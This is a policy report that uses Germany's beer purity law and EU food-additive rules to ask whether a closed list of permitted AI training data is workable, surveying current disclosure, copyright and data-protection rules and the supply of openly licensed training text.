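Taylor says that the Reinheitsgebot does not settle whether a brewer may add calcium chloride or use pure oxygen to aerate the wort. Brewers and authorities have had to work out many such details between them, and a drinker who knows only the four ingredients would not guess the results.

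### Permits and other names

A brewer outside Bavaria who wants to add something openly can apply for a special-beer permit. In Brandenburg, according to a leaflet from Stadt Brandenburg an der Havel, the application needs no particular form but must describe the whole brewing process, including which ingredients are added, how much of each and when. The brewer must also enclose the planned label, though a small brewpub can send an extract from its menu. The application gives the authority much more detail than drinkers get about an ordinary beer.

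Brewers cannot get a permit for everything. On the leaflet's tentative reading, a brewpub's cherry beer, sometimes made with sugar added for a second fermentation, is not beer in the legal sense. People who run brewing courses also need a permit if they sell special beers at festivals, because the exemption for home brewers does not cover them.

A brewer can avoid the permit by calling the product a "mixed beer drink". Breweries have sold beer with lemonade, cola or syrup this way. The beer regulation otherwise reserves the word "beer" for drinks that follow the brewing rules, and forbids other names or pictures that would make customers think a drink was beer. Foreign beers may use the name if they can use it, or an equivalent one, in their home country. So for German brewers the closed list is partly a rule about labels. Carsten Johne, a commentator in the Universität Jena newsletter, thinks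 the label matters a great deal commercially, and expects that a brewery would sooner stop making a drink than try to win over beer drinkers under another name.

### The Neuzelle case

The Klosterbrauerei (monastery brewery) in Neuzelle, in the eastern state of Brandenburg, makes a dark beer called Schwarzer Abt ("Black Abbot") that contains invert sugar syrup. DW's *Brewer Wins Legal Battle* (2005) attributes the recipe to monks, while ProBrewer, a trade website, stresses that the East German government had allowed such additions. After reunification, the *Bierverordnung* (1990) let eastern producers keep selling what East German law had permitted, but only in the east and only until the end of 1992.

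Helmut Fritsche bought the brewery in 1993 from the agency selling off East German state businesses. The syrup was now a problem because the law allowed added sugar only in top-fermented beer, and Schwarzer Abt is bottom-fermented. Fritsche applied for a special-beer permit, arguing that he was continuing a local tradition.

The authorities refused the brewery an exemption, and in November 1996 the administrative court in Frankfurt an der Oder agreed with them. The exemption does not cover substitutes for malt or hops, and the court considered sugar a typical malt substitute. The brewery added the sugar only after filtration, when it would no longer ferment, but the court thought this made no difference.

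Fritsche went on selling the drink. ProBrewer translates the original label as "A Specialty Made From Schwarzbier, With Invert Sugar Syrup Added Afterward". In 2003 he shortened this to "Schwarzbier", which is German for black beer. The local food inspectors ordered him to restore the long version, and he faced a fine of 20,000 euros. He complained that a brewer a few miles away in Poland could sell a similar drink in Germany as beer.

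On 24 February 2005 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the earlier judgment because the brewery made the beer in the ordinary way from barley malt and only then added syrup, so the syrup did not replace any malt. According to Transblawg, a blog on legal translation, the syrup amounted to 2–3%. The court held that the Reinheitsgebot protects tradition and quality, not health, and that the authorities must therefore be generous with exceptions. It also held that Schwarzer Abt qualified as a special beer, and that if Fritsche could brew it he must also be able to sell it. DW reports that he had to disclose the syrup on the label.

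So the brewery may call its sugared beer "beer", though some summaries still get this wrong. Seenland Oder-Spree's *Klosterbrauerei Neuzelle*, a regional tourism page, says the drink cannot be called beer and must use the name "Black Abbot" instead. The jury that gave the brewery a business prize in the year of the judgment got this right in Zukunftspreis Brandenburg's *Klosterbrauerei Neuzelle GmbH* (2005). Another ProBrewer report is wrong to describe the case as a victory over the Reinheitsgebot, because the court left the list unchanged and applied an exemption already in the law.

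Johne welcomed the result but regretted that the court had not said how far a brewer could go. He asked whether a German brewer could now make a rice beer and sell it as such. The court's reasoning suggests not, if the rice replaced malt. But it favours brewers who follow the list until the last step and then add something else. An AI developer could make a similar argument after training a model on permitted data and finishing it with a small amount of something not on the list, though that last step might affect the model much more than 2–3% of syrup affects a beer.

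### Customers as enforcers

Beervana argues that customers also began to enforce the law once brewers had made it a selling point. Since 1994, for example, the German brewers' association has celebrated a "Day of German Beer" every 23 April, the date usually given for the 1516 decree. Matthias Trum, the Bamberg brewer, calls the Reinheitsgebot "the holy cow" and believes a brewery would not survive if people found out it had departed from the law.

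Customer expectations also restrict beers that the law allows. Trum has to reassure customers that each new beer is traditional, even when its ingredients are legal. Florian Kuplent, a brewer in St. Louis, says that German brewers spent more than 50 years telling people that four or five styles were fine and everything else was bad beer. Now that they want to sell new flavours, they have to overcome their own advertising. The permitted ingredients allow more variety than those few styles. Hans-Peter Drexler of the Schneider brewery has made wheat beers with new hop varieties and aged some in wooden barrels.

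Customers also can't easily check a brewery. They can't tell whether the carbon dioxide came from a tank, and most have probably never heard of PVPP. Kuplent worries that customers will hear about the clarifying agents, malt extract and water salts and decide the whole claim is false. A brewer may therefore have as much to fear from a lawful practice that sounds impure as from an actual violation.

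Neuzelle is some evidence against Trum's prediction. Fritsche fought publicly for ten years for the right to put sugar in his beer, and ProBrewer reports that the coverage helped his small brewery stand out among Germany's roughly 1,200 breweries. When it won the prize in 2005, it was making eleven beers and planned more. One brewery proves little, but customers may be more willing to accept a forbidden ingredient listed on the label than one they discover for themselves.

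## Which rules already list or restrict what may be used, in food and in AI?

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008* (2008), which is still in force, food companies may use only the preservatives, colours, sweeteners and other additives on an EU list. The EU has a regular procedure for changing this list, whereas brewers who wanted to change the beer list had to petition a duke, win over a parliament or go to court.

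### How an additive gets onto the EU list

Each entry gives the additive's name and E number, the foods it may go into and the conditions of use, so an additive that is legal in one food may be illegal in another. Any maximum amount must be the lowest that achieves the desired effect, and must take account of how much of the additive people probably get from other foods. Where an entry sets no maximum, producers may use as much as the purpose requires.

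An additive qualifies for the list only if the available evidence raises no safety concern at the proposed level, producers have a reasonable need for it that they can't practicably meet in another way, and its use doesn't mislead consumers. It must also benefit consumers, for instance by making food keep longer.

A similar test of need would be hard to apply to training data. A developer could probably show that it needs some code or medical text, but it would struggle to show that it needs a particular web page, because removing any one page makes almost no difference to the model.

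Approval also depends on how a company makes the additive. If the production method, the starting materials or the particle size changes significantly, the result legally counts as a different additive and needs a new entry or a revised specification. One example in the regulation is a switch from extracting a substance from a plant to producing it with microbes.

The list is closed, but it covers only a small part of what people eat. A baker needs no entry for flour. The regulation also leaves out nutrients and processing aids, which may leave unavoidable residues as long as these pose no health risk and have no technological effect in the finished food. The EU thus regulates the minor components tightly and leaves the main ones alone, whereas the beer law restricts the main ones. (The regulation lets some countries keep older, stricter bans for traditional foods, and Germany does so for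 beer brewed under the Reinheitsgebot.)

A companion law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1331/2008* (2008), sets out the procedure for changing the list. A member state or any interested party, such as a manufacturer, can apply to the European Commission, which can also start the procedure itself. The Commission acknowledges an application within 14 working days. The Commission asks the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a scientific opinion if the change could affect human health.

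EFSA has nine months from receiving a valid application to give its opinion. It can extend this period if it needs more information from the applicant. If the applicant doesn't send the information in time, EFSA completes its opinion without it.

The Commission then has another nine months to put a draft regulation before a committee of the member states. Besides safety, it may consider economic, ethical and traditional factors and whether inspectors could enforce the rule. It may depart from EFSA's opinion if it explains why, or drop the proposal at any stage. If it goes ahead, it adopts the change under what the European Commission's *Common Authorisation Procedure* calls the "regulatory procedure with scrutiny", in which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still object.

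An applicant may therefore wait 18 months for a draft, or longer if officials extend the deadlines. That may be tolerable for a sweetener that will sell for decades, but it would be a serious delay for an AI developer with a new kind of training material, such as records of agents' attempts at software tasks. The developer might have moved on to a different technique by the time approval came.

The Commission can act faster to remove an additive in urgent cases. Producers must also report new information that might affect the safety assessment, and the regulation requires continuous observation of listed additives. A list of training data would need a similar arrangement, because researchers may discover that a source is harmful only after it has been listed. But removing the source from the list would not undo its effect on models already trained on it.

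### The American exemption

American law also requires approval for food additives, but it exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. According to HHS, the US health department, manufacturers have been able to make this judgment themselves since 1958. They can choose whether to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

A company that wants to sell a substance can decide for itself that the substance needs no approval. The FDA has more than 1,200 GRAS notices on file, but it can't count the substances it was never notified about.

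On 11 August 2026 the FDA published a proposal to make GRAS notices compulsory. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Mandate GRAS Notices for Food Substances* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the proposal would still not require approval before sale. A company could sell a substance before notifying the FDA, with no fixed deadline for each new product. Failure to notify would not automatically make the food illegal, but the FDA would consider it when choosing which substances to review.

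Companies could register substances already on the market with a short form that includes no safety data. The FDA would publish these registrations with a warning that publication does not mean the agency has reviewed the substance.

The public can comment until 9 December 2026, so in early December the exemption still stands and notices remain voluntary. The FDA may face a legal challenge if it adopts the rule. In 2016 it declined to require notices because it lacked explicit authority from Congress, and a federal court upheld that decision in 2021. HHS says it wants to work with Congress to close the loophole entirely, which would probably take new legislation.

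The FDA expects about 210 notices a year under the new rule. It would have 180 days to evaluate each one, and could extend this twice by 90 days. If a regulator reviewed sources of training data at a similar pace, developers would press for an exemption for obviously harmless data. Most data might then enter through the exemption, with developers judging what counts as harmless, and the list would not be closed in practice.

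### Rules that require disclosure

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including a free and open one, to publish a summary of the content used to train it, but it does not forbid any data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

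Developers must name large public datasets and describe what they scraped from the web. They must also list the top 10% of scraped internet domains by amount of content, though smaller companies need list only the top 5% or the top 1,000. They can give much less detail about licensed data, and can describe other private datasets in general terms unless these are publicly known. They report the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, by choosing one of three very broad ranges, and they don't have to reveal the mixture.

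The Commission designed these limits to protect trade secrets. Because of them, even a complete summary would give much less detail than an ingredient list. A reader might learn that a developer scraped a certain forum, but not which posts it kept or whether those posts made up a large share of the training data.

The Commission's AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check work by work whether a developer used particular content. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

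Compliance began slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, after what they describe as an exhaustive search. By early August, the AI Accountability Lab had counted 39, only one of them from a Chinese developer, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

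The lab, where two of the earlier study's authors work, gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Most developers cited Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, without stating which version. Because each version contains different pages, the name alone doesn't identify the data. EU food law deals with a similar problem by requiring a specification for each additive as well as a name.

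These grades reflect the lab's own criteria, and its count of about 20 missing summaries is uncertain. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, which may be lawful if Sol is built on Luna. The missing website names are stronger evidence. A closed list would require much more detailed records, and developers had not supplied even this much by the day enforcement began. The threat of fines may change that.

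California's AB 2013 has a similar aim. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law does not prohibit any data source. It also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on the state's general law against unfair competition. Another California bill, AB 412, would also have required developers to document the copyrighted works they used, but Kyrychenko and colleagues report that it was not adopted.

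### Rules about the quality of a dataset

The AI Act's data rule for high-risk systems sets quality requirements and doesn't list permitted or forbidden sources. These systems include ones used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. According to heise online's *Data quality*, the German information security agency BSI sums up the requirement as data that is relevant, representative, accurate and complete. The agency has published a catalogue of ten quality criteria and 143 metrics and methods to help developers meet it.

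A closed list would not make a dataset representative. A set of medical images can consist entirely of approved scans and still contain too few of older women. Conversely, a dataset could be representative of the web because it included dangerous or stolen material.

The rule is not yet in effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The rule covers particular uses of AI, so a company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't have to meet it just because the model is highly capable.

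### Rules that exclude some data

EU copyright law works like a negative list that any copyright owner can add to. The 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable form. Kyrychenko and colleagues caution that lawyers still dispute whether this exception covers AI training. If it does, developers may train on any work they can lawfully access unless its owner has opted out.

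The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Developers can then exclude a site automatically, without negotiating with its owner. But the owner has to know about robots.txt and act before the crawler arrives, and a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's websites cannot control those sites' robots.txt files.

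Other countries have chosen different defaults. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, Japan allows commercial training on copyrighted works, reportedly even those from illegal sites. Singapore requires lawful access. South Korea's Copyright Commission emphasised in its 2023 guidelines that developers need permission, which puts the burden on the developer, as a positive list would. But each copyright owner decides separately, and no public authority approves a source for everyone.

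China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, covers the security of generative AI services and restricts their training data by content. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must examine a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The developer checks again after collection.

This test applies to whole sources, so if 6% of a forum's posts are illegal or harmful, the other 94% are excluded too. That wastes usable data, but a developer can estimate the percentage from a sample instead of reading everything. The standard doesn't name approved sources, and a new website needs no authorisation if it passes. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which carries no penalty of its own, though Chinese officials can use it when they assess a service before its public launch.

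A 2026 proposal in *Science* is much narrower. It would sort biological data into tiers by hazard and restrict access to the most hazardous. Whoever holds the data would have to apply the restrictions before a developer obtained it. A regulator would need to classify only biological data. The proposal so far has no legal force and no penalty.

### Rules that forbid data by default

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts one class of data much as a closed list would. Article 9 bans the processing of sensitive personal data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin, unless a listed exception applies. Hacker (2026) explains in *AI in EU Law* that a developer can't escape the ban by showing that the benefits outweigh the harm to the people concerned. The developer needs an exception that fits, and for a commercial product explicit consent is often the only one.

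The EU's Court of Justice has held that the ban also covers data whose processing allows someone to infer sensitive information. A person's posts about fasting, for example, might reveal their religion without mentioning it. A large collection of web text will almost certainly contain such material, and developers can't ask everyone in it for consent. Hacker concludes that, without a new exemption, training AI in the EU is almost impossible in practice for most commercially relevant uses.

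But a court in Cologne refused to apply the ban this way in a case about Meta's AI training. It reasoned that EU legislators knew about training on mass data when they passed the AI Act and could not have assumed it was fundamentally unlawful. Hacker calls the judgment "spectacularly misguided" but agrees that developers need an exemption, preferably one limited to socially beneficial, high-impact sectors. The Commission has proposed a broad exemption that would require developers to avoid collecting sensitive data and to remove any they find.

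The ban in this dispute was already law, but it conflicted with how developers build large models, and neither the Cologne court nor the Commission was willing to let it stop them. Courts and regulators might treat a closed list for frontier AI the same way unless developers could train competitive models with what it allowed.

The most direct example of a positive list is a private certification run by Fairly Trained, a nonprofit founded in 2024. It covers generative AI models whose developers use only data they own, data they have licensed for training, and data that is openly licensed or in the public domain. Developers can't qualify by arguing that copyright law allowed them to use other works without permission.

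The scheme is voluntary, so a developer that breaks the rules risks losing only its certificate. It also doesn't keep out dangerous information, and neither does any other list based on legal rights.

### The nearest match

The table compares the main rules on training data as they stand in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it specifies | Who decides | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, public summary | Sources to disclose | Developers report, AI Office checks the form | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
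| California's AB 2013 | Facts to disclose about datasets | Developers report | None of its own | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Qualities of a dataset | Developers, then authorities | Fines | From December 2027 |
| EU copyright opt-outs | Works to leave out | Each copyright owner | Copyright claims in court | In force |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Grounds for rejecting a source | Developers test sources | None of its own | In effect, recommended |
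| Biological data tiers | Hazardous data to restrict | Not settled in law | None | Proposal |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Permitted grounds for using sensitive data | Legislators, data protection authorities and courts | Up to 4% of turnover or €20 million | In force |
| Fairly Trained certificate | Permitted kinds of rights to data | The nonprofit | Loss of the certificate | Voluntary |

Fairly Trained's certificate comes closest to a closed list, since it allows developers to use only the data it specifies. Article 9 is the closest of the binding rules, but it covers only sensitive personal data and lists grounds for using that data rather than approved sources.

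None of these rules requires a public authority to examine each candidate and approve it for everyone, as the Commission and EFSA do for additives. The Chinese standard is perhaps a more practical starting point for such an authority, because it uses sampling to assess whole sources. To turn it into a positive list, officials would have to approve each source before developers could use it. They would also have to decide what to do when a source changes after approval, as websites often do.

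## Is there enough permitted data to train a frontier model?

Developers have already trained models on restricted collections of text, usually to avoid copyright disputes. Their results suggest that the supply depends mainly on which text the list admits. The largest collections of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text hold between half a trillion and two trillion tokens, while large open-weight models released by mid-2025 were trained on between 14 and 36 trillion. A list that admits any website whose owner hasn't objected provides enough text for a training run of at least 15 trillion tokens.

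### Models trained only on open text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a mostly English collection with an unusually well-documented admission rule. The team admitted a text only if it was in the public domain or carried a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. They also left out AI-generated text, because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce text that is free to license.

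The team could not rely on licence labels. People repost copyrighted material under free licences that they have no right to grant, so the team excluded whole sources it couldn't trust, including OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers. A Creative Commons mark on a web page may apply only to a photograph, so team members checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. The team collected 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, of which 1.8 terabytes remained after it removed duplicates, scanning errors, toxic text and poor code.

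The team used this text to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The table compares them with two Llama models of the same size and token budget, and with the more recent Qwen3 8B. MMLU consists of exam questions. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday situation, and in HumanEval it has ten attempts to solve each programming problem.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
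|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7% | 42.4% | 62.6% | 36.5% |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4% | 34.8% | 76.2% | 19.9% |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 49.8% | 64.4% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8% | 45.8% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 94.5% |

When trained on the same number of tokens, Comma did better than Llama on exams and code but worse on questions about everyday situations. However, the comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, so part of Comma's lead may come from newer filtering methods.

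A smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison by training identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on Comma's data averaged 40.8% across seven tests, ahead of those trained on three other open collections (36.2% to 37.6%). The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered but unlicensed web dataset, reached 43.7%. So the restriction modestly lowered scores even when every model received the same amount of text.

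The gap to Qwen3 is much larger, but Kandpal and colleagues warn against reading much into it because Qwen3 had 18 to 36 times the training budget. For a closed list, though, the budget is part of the problem, because a developer limited to the Common Pile does not have 36 trillion tokens to use.

Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is larger and covers many more languages. It contains about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, including government records, old books and newspapers, research papers and code. It includes papers that OpenAlex lists as openly licensed, although the Common Pile team considered those labels unreliable.

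The company Pleias trained two small models on the corpus. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9%. It scored 52.6% and 54.1% on two tests of everyday reasoning, against 59.4% and 59.3% for Gemma. Each question on these tests has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Langlais and colleagues call the models comparable to others of their size but concede that the corpus is large enough only for small models.

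Compilers of open collections disagree about whether to include texts under share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a text to release the result on the same terms. The Common Pile includes them, while KL3M, a collection made up almost entirely of government documents, does not. Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites), Wikipedia and Wikipedia's sister projects all use share-alike licences. A closed list that excluded those licences could remove these sources, which together supplied 22% of the tokens in Comma's main training mixture.

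Newer projects have made compromises. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained mostly on openly available data. This is a weaker condition than open licensing, because anyone can download a web crawl full of copyrighted pages. The developers also used machine-translated and synthetic German text, and they bought access to one commercial corpus, which made up 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase. They promised to publish the size of every source and how many times they repeated it, which a regulator would need to know.

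### Looser rules and narrower ones

The Swiss model Apertus shows how much more text an opt-out rule leaves. Its developers checked the robots.txt files of the million largest English-language domains and the million largest domains in other languages, and applied the opt-outs retroactively to all the web data they had from those domains, back to 2013. They treated a site without an accessible file as permitted. *Apertus* reports that the filter removed an estimated 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The developers trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

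The loss would be larger if a list also excluded data that websites' terms of service restrict. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that such terms restrict crawling for 45% of C4, a widely used web dataset, while only 5% is fully blocked. That 5% includes a disproportionate share of the best-maintained sites.

The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B (67.3%) and a little below Qwen2.5 72B (69.8%). On MMLU it scored 65.2%, well below Llama's 75.9% and Qwen's 83.3%.

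The data rule is probably not the main cause, since it removed so little data. The developers devoted about 40% of the training text to languages other than English. They also suspect that their learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was too low. OLMo 2, another model with public training data, scored 71.9% on MMLU with fewer than half as many parameters.

People familiar with Apertus also disagree about how much its data rules matter. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi of the firm Artificialy estimates that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch, and thinks closing the gap would take more training, computing capacity and money. His colleague Binaghi attributes a slight quality gap to Apertus's reliance on public data that meets copyright requirements. Imanol Schlag, one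 of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus isn't meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

Apertus 1.5 was released on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre that hosts the project. It continues the first version's training, bringing the totals to 17 trillion tokens for the larger model and 19 trillion for the smaller, and adds images and audio. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers respected opt-outs "where possible". They released the model before publishing its benchmark results.

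Other developers have permitted far less text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) limits its training data to Polish material printed between 1800 and 1918. The corpus has 3.1 billion words, and the largest model has 349 million parameters. The author paid for the computing personally and published a ledger of each document's source. A cut-off date is easy to state, and text this old raises few copyright problems, but a model trained only on it can't write software or discuss antibiotics.

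A developer can also start with a small approved collection and use models to expand it. *SYNTH* (2025) describes how Pleias used fine-tuned models to turn about 50,000 Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had selected as essential into exercises, worked solutions, conversations and stories. Pleias's dataset card lists 58,698 articles and about 75 billion tokens.

Pleias trained two models on fewer than 200 billion tokens of this material. It reports that the larger one, Baguettotron, with 321 million parameters, was the best of its size on three common benchmarks. Similar or weaker models had needed 10 to 50 times as much data, according to Pleias, but that comparison excludes the text used to train the models that wrote the exercises. The final training runs took less than 1,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, while the whole project, including writing the exercises,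 took 20,000. Pleias left code out of the training data, and it doubts that fully synthetic training will produce a "gpt-5 at home" for now.

### Token budgets and repetition

Developers of large models often publish the total amount of training text but seldom its composition. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documentation for 41 open-weight releases up to August 2026. Developers adequately disclosed the size of the pretraining data for 37 of them, the mix of subject areas for three, and the mix of languages for two.

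Newer releases often disclose less information. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, while the report on Llama 3.1 gave proportions only for broad categories. Ul Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the disclosure score fell in eleven and rose in six.

Developers of leading closed models generally disclose even less, so we have to estimate how much data a frontier model needs from the 14 to 36 trillion tokens that Langlais and colleagues give for DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. These totals may include repeated and synthetic text, so the amount of distinct text could be much smaller.

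These figures are enough to estimate how often a developer would have to repeat permitted text. The next table divides the filtered Common Pile by category, using the team's conversion of about 4 gigabytes to a billion tokens.

| Permitted category | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Patents | 165 |
| Research papers | 88 |
| Code | 65 |
| Books, mostly old | 34 |
| Forums and software discussions | 34 |
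| Law and government | 32 |
| Wikis | 18 |
| Web pages and news | 15 |
| Video transcripts and task datasets | 5 |
| Textbooks and other teaching material | 4 |
| Total | 460 |

Matching Qwen 3's 36 trillion training tokens would take 78 passes through the 460-billion-token collection, and even 14 trillion would take 30. With Common Corpus, the figures are 18 and 7. Adding both collections to KL3M (1.2 trillion tokens) and the Open License Corpus (228 billion) gives about 3.9 trillion tokens, which would reduce the passes to nine and about four. This sum overstates the total because the collections overlap. For example, the two big ones both include Stack Exchange and Wikipedia.

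An average also obscures how unevenly developers use their sources. Patents are the largest category, but the Comma team used only a quarter of them because the amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. To reach 1 trillion tokens, the team used the sources it valued most, such as Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, six times each. If a developer kept the same proportions for 36 trillion tokens, the model would train on those sources 216 times.

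Repeating a text in training helps less each time. A second pass usually still improves the model's next-token predictions, but the model has already learned some of what it can from the text. Kandpal and colleagues cite research suggesting diminishing returns at extreme levels of repetition, and other work in which heavy duplication made models worse and led them to memorise more. They also cite evidence that repeating good text can be better than adding new low-quality text, so some repetition is sensible.

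The two Comma models offer a rough test of repeating data. The 2-trillion-token version went through the same mixture about twice, and through some sources as many as 16 times. Its average score was 2.7 points higher than the 1-trillion-token version's. Llama's average rose by 2.4 points between its 1-trillion and 2-trillion versions, though Meta changed other things as well. On one set of difficult science questions, Comma's score fell from 52.8% to 45.8%. These results suggest that a developer can repeat its best sources a dozen times or so and still gain something, but they are weak evidence about the effects of 78 passes, let alone 216.

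Developers can limit memorisation with a training method that skips some tokens when calculating the loss. The Apertus team used this method and planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times. The models rarely reproduced the passages word for word. This reduces the copyright risk of repeating data, but it doesn't help models learn more from later passes over the data.

All these counts are for a list based on licences. A list meant to keep models safe could include copyrighted newspapers and textbooks, and the main limit would then be the time it takes to approve sources. An official who spent ten minutes on each of the two million domains that the Apertus team tried to check would need about 330,000 hours, or roughly 190 years of full-time work. A large agency could manage that, though ten minutes is not long to judge a site with a million pages.

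### What a list would leave out

Frontier models also learn from images, for which clear licences are much rarer. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5 billion images collected from the web, and found that fewer than 0.01% were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. That would leave roughly half a million images. Many of the others may be legal to use in some places, but that possibility isn't enough to put them on a closed list.

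Shcherbakov and colleagues found that filtering by licence also introduced what they call severe bias, in both the images' technical properties and their content. This is unsurprising, since people who attach a licence to their pictures presumably differ from those who don't. An opt-out system distorted the dataset less. They point out that copyright compliance can therefore conflict with rules that require representative data, such as the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems.

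Openly licensed text comes largely from institutions such as patent offices, courts, universities and libraries. Kandpal and colleagues link Comma's weak HellaSwag score to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports. A model trained only on such text might be better at explaining a patent claim than at explaining how to fix a puncture.

Recent books and news are scarce too. The books in the Common Pile are mostly ones whose American copyright has expired, which at the time meant books published before 1929. Its news comes from 20 outlets that use open licences and amounts to fewer than 100 million tokens. The outlets include Meduza, an independent Russian outlet, and Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, but no major Western newspaper. An open licence does not indicate whether a text is reliable.

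Old text also causes problems. Langlais and colleagues found that many books and newspapers in their corpus, most of them at least 80 years old, contained language that would be unacceptable today, so they built a classifier to filter out the worst of it. Scanning errors were also very common, so they trained a model to correct them. On badly damaged pages, this model may rewrite the text instead of restoring it.

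Among research papers, medicine is well covered because many funders require open publication. The Common Pile's largest set of papers has about 2.4 million in medicine but only 31,000 in law, 28,000 in philosophy and 27,000 in art. Even in medicine, a strict licence rule would exclude many articles for reasons unrelated to their quality. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that only 1,431 of 2,657 research articles met its licence rule.

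Most languages would have very little text. The Comma team filtered out nearly everything that wasn't in English. The Common Corpus team deliberately included other languages, but only nine have at least 10 billion tokens, and 85% of the scientific documents are in English. The developers of Apertus drew most of its many languages from a general web crawl, so a stricter licence rule would exclude much of that text. An authority that wanted the list to serve speakers of Romanian or Bengali would probably have to pay for scanning, translation or new writing, or relax the rule for those languages.

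### Could developers manage with less?

The supply of open text is growing. About half of the datable material in the Common Pile was created in 2020 or later, so the amount has been doubling roughly every five years. At that rate, a collection the size of Common Corpus would take about two decades to reach 36 trillion tokens. Compilers can shorten that time by finding open text that others have overlooked. Langlais and colleagues argue that much of it is barely visible online, often because it sits in PDFs that ordinary crawls miss.

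However, developers without a closed list can search the same places. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* reports that its compilers had "effectively exhausted" the web pages in Common Crawl's archives and then extracted more than 3 trillion tokens from the PDFs. This one neglected format yielded more tokens than all of Common Corpus.

A more promising reply is that developers now need fewer tokens to reach a given level of performance. Datology AI, which sells data curation, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of its synthetic data beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from an older synthetic dataset. Baguettotron's results also suggest that developers can use fewer tokens. Both claims come from companies promoting their own data and concern models far smaller than a frontier model.

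Another method could suit a closed list particularly well because it needs no outside text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a model on how the documents in a fixed dataset relate to each other. The model then writes a large new corpus, and the team trains on the old and new text together.

Some recent developers also use smaller corpora than developers used in 2025. A developer could match the 8.2 trillion tokens of the Korean model A.X K2 with roughly four passes through Common Corpus, fewer than were used for Comma's best sources. If repeated passes count, there might already be enough permitted text for a fairly large model, although it would be weaker on recent events, everyday life and most languages. It would also probably trail unrestricted models, whose developers can apply the same efficiency methods to better data.

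Frontier developers also need step-by-step records of reasoning and software use, which people rarely write down, as *SYNTH* points out. Common Corpus contains no examples for instruction training. Developers under a closed list would have to pay people to write such material or, if the list allowed it, generate it with models.

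## Does leaving material out keep a model from learning dangerous things?

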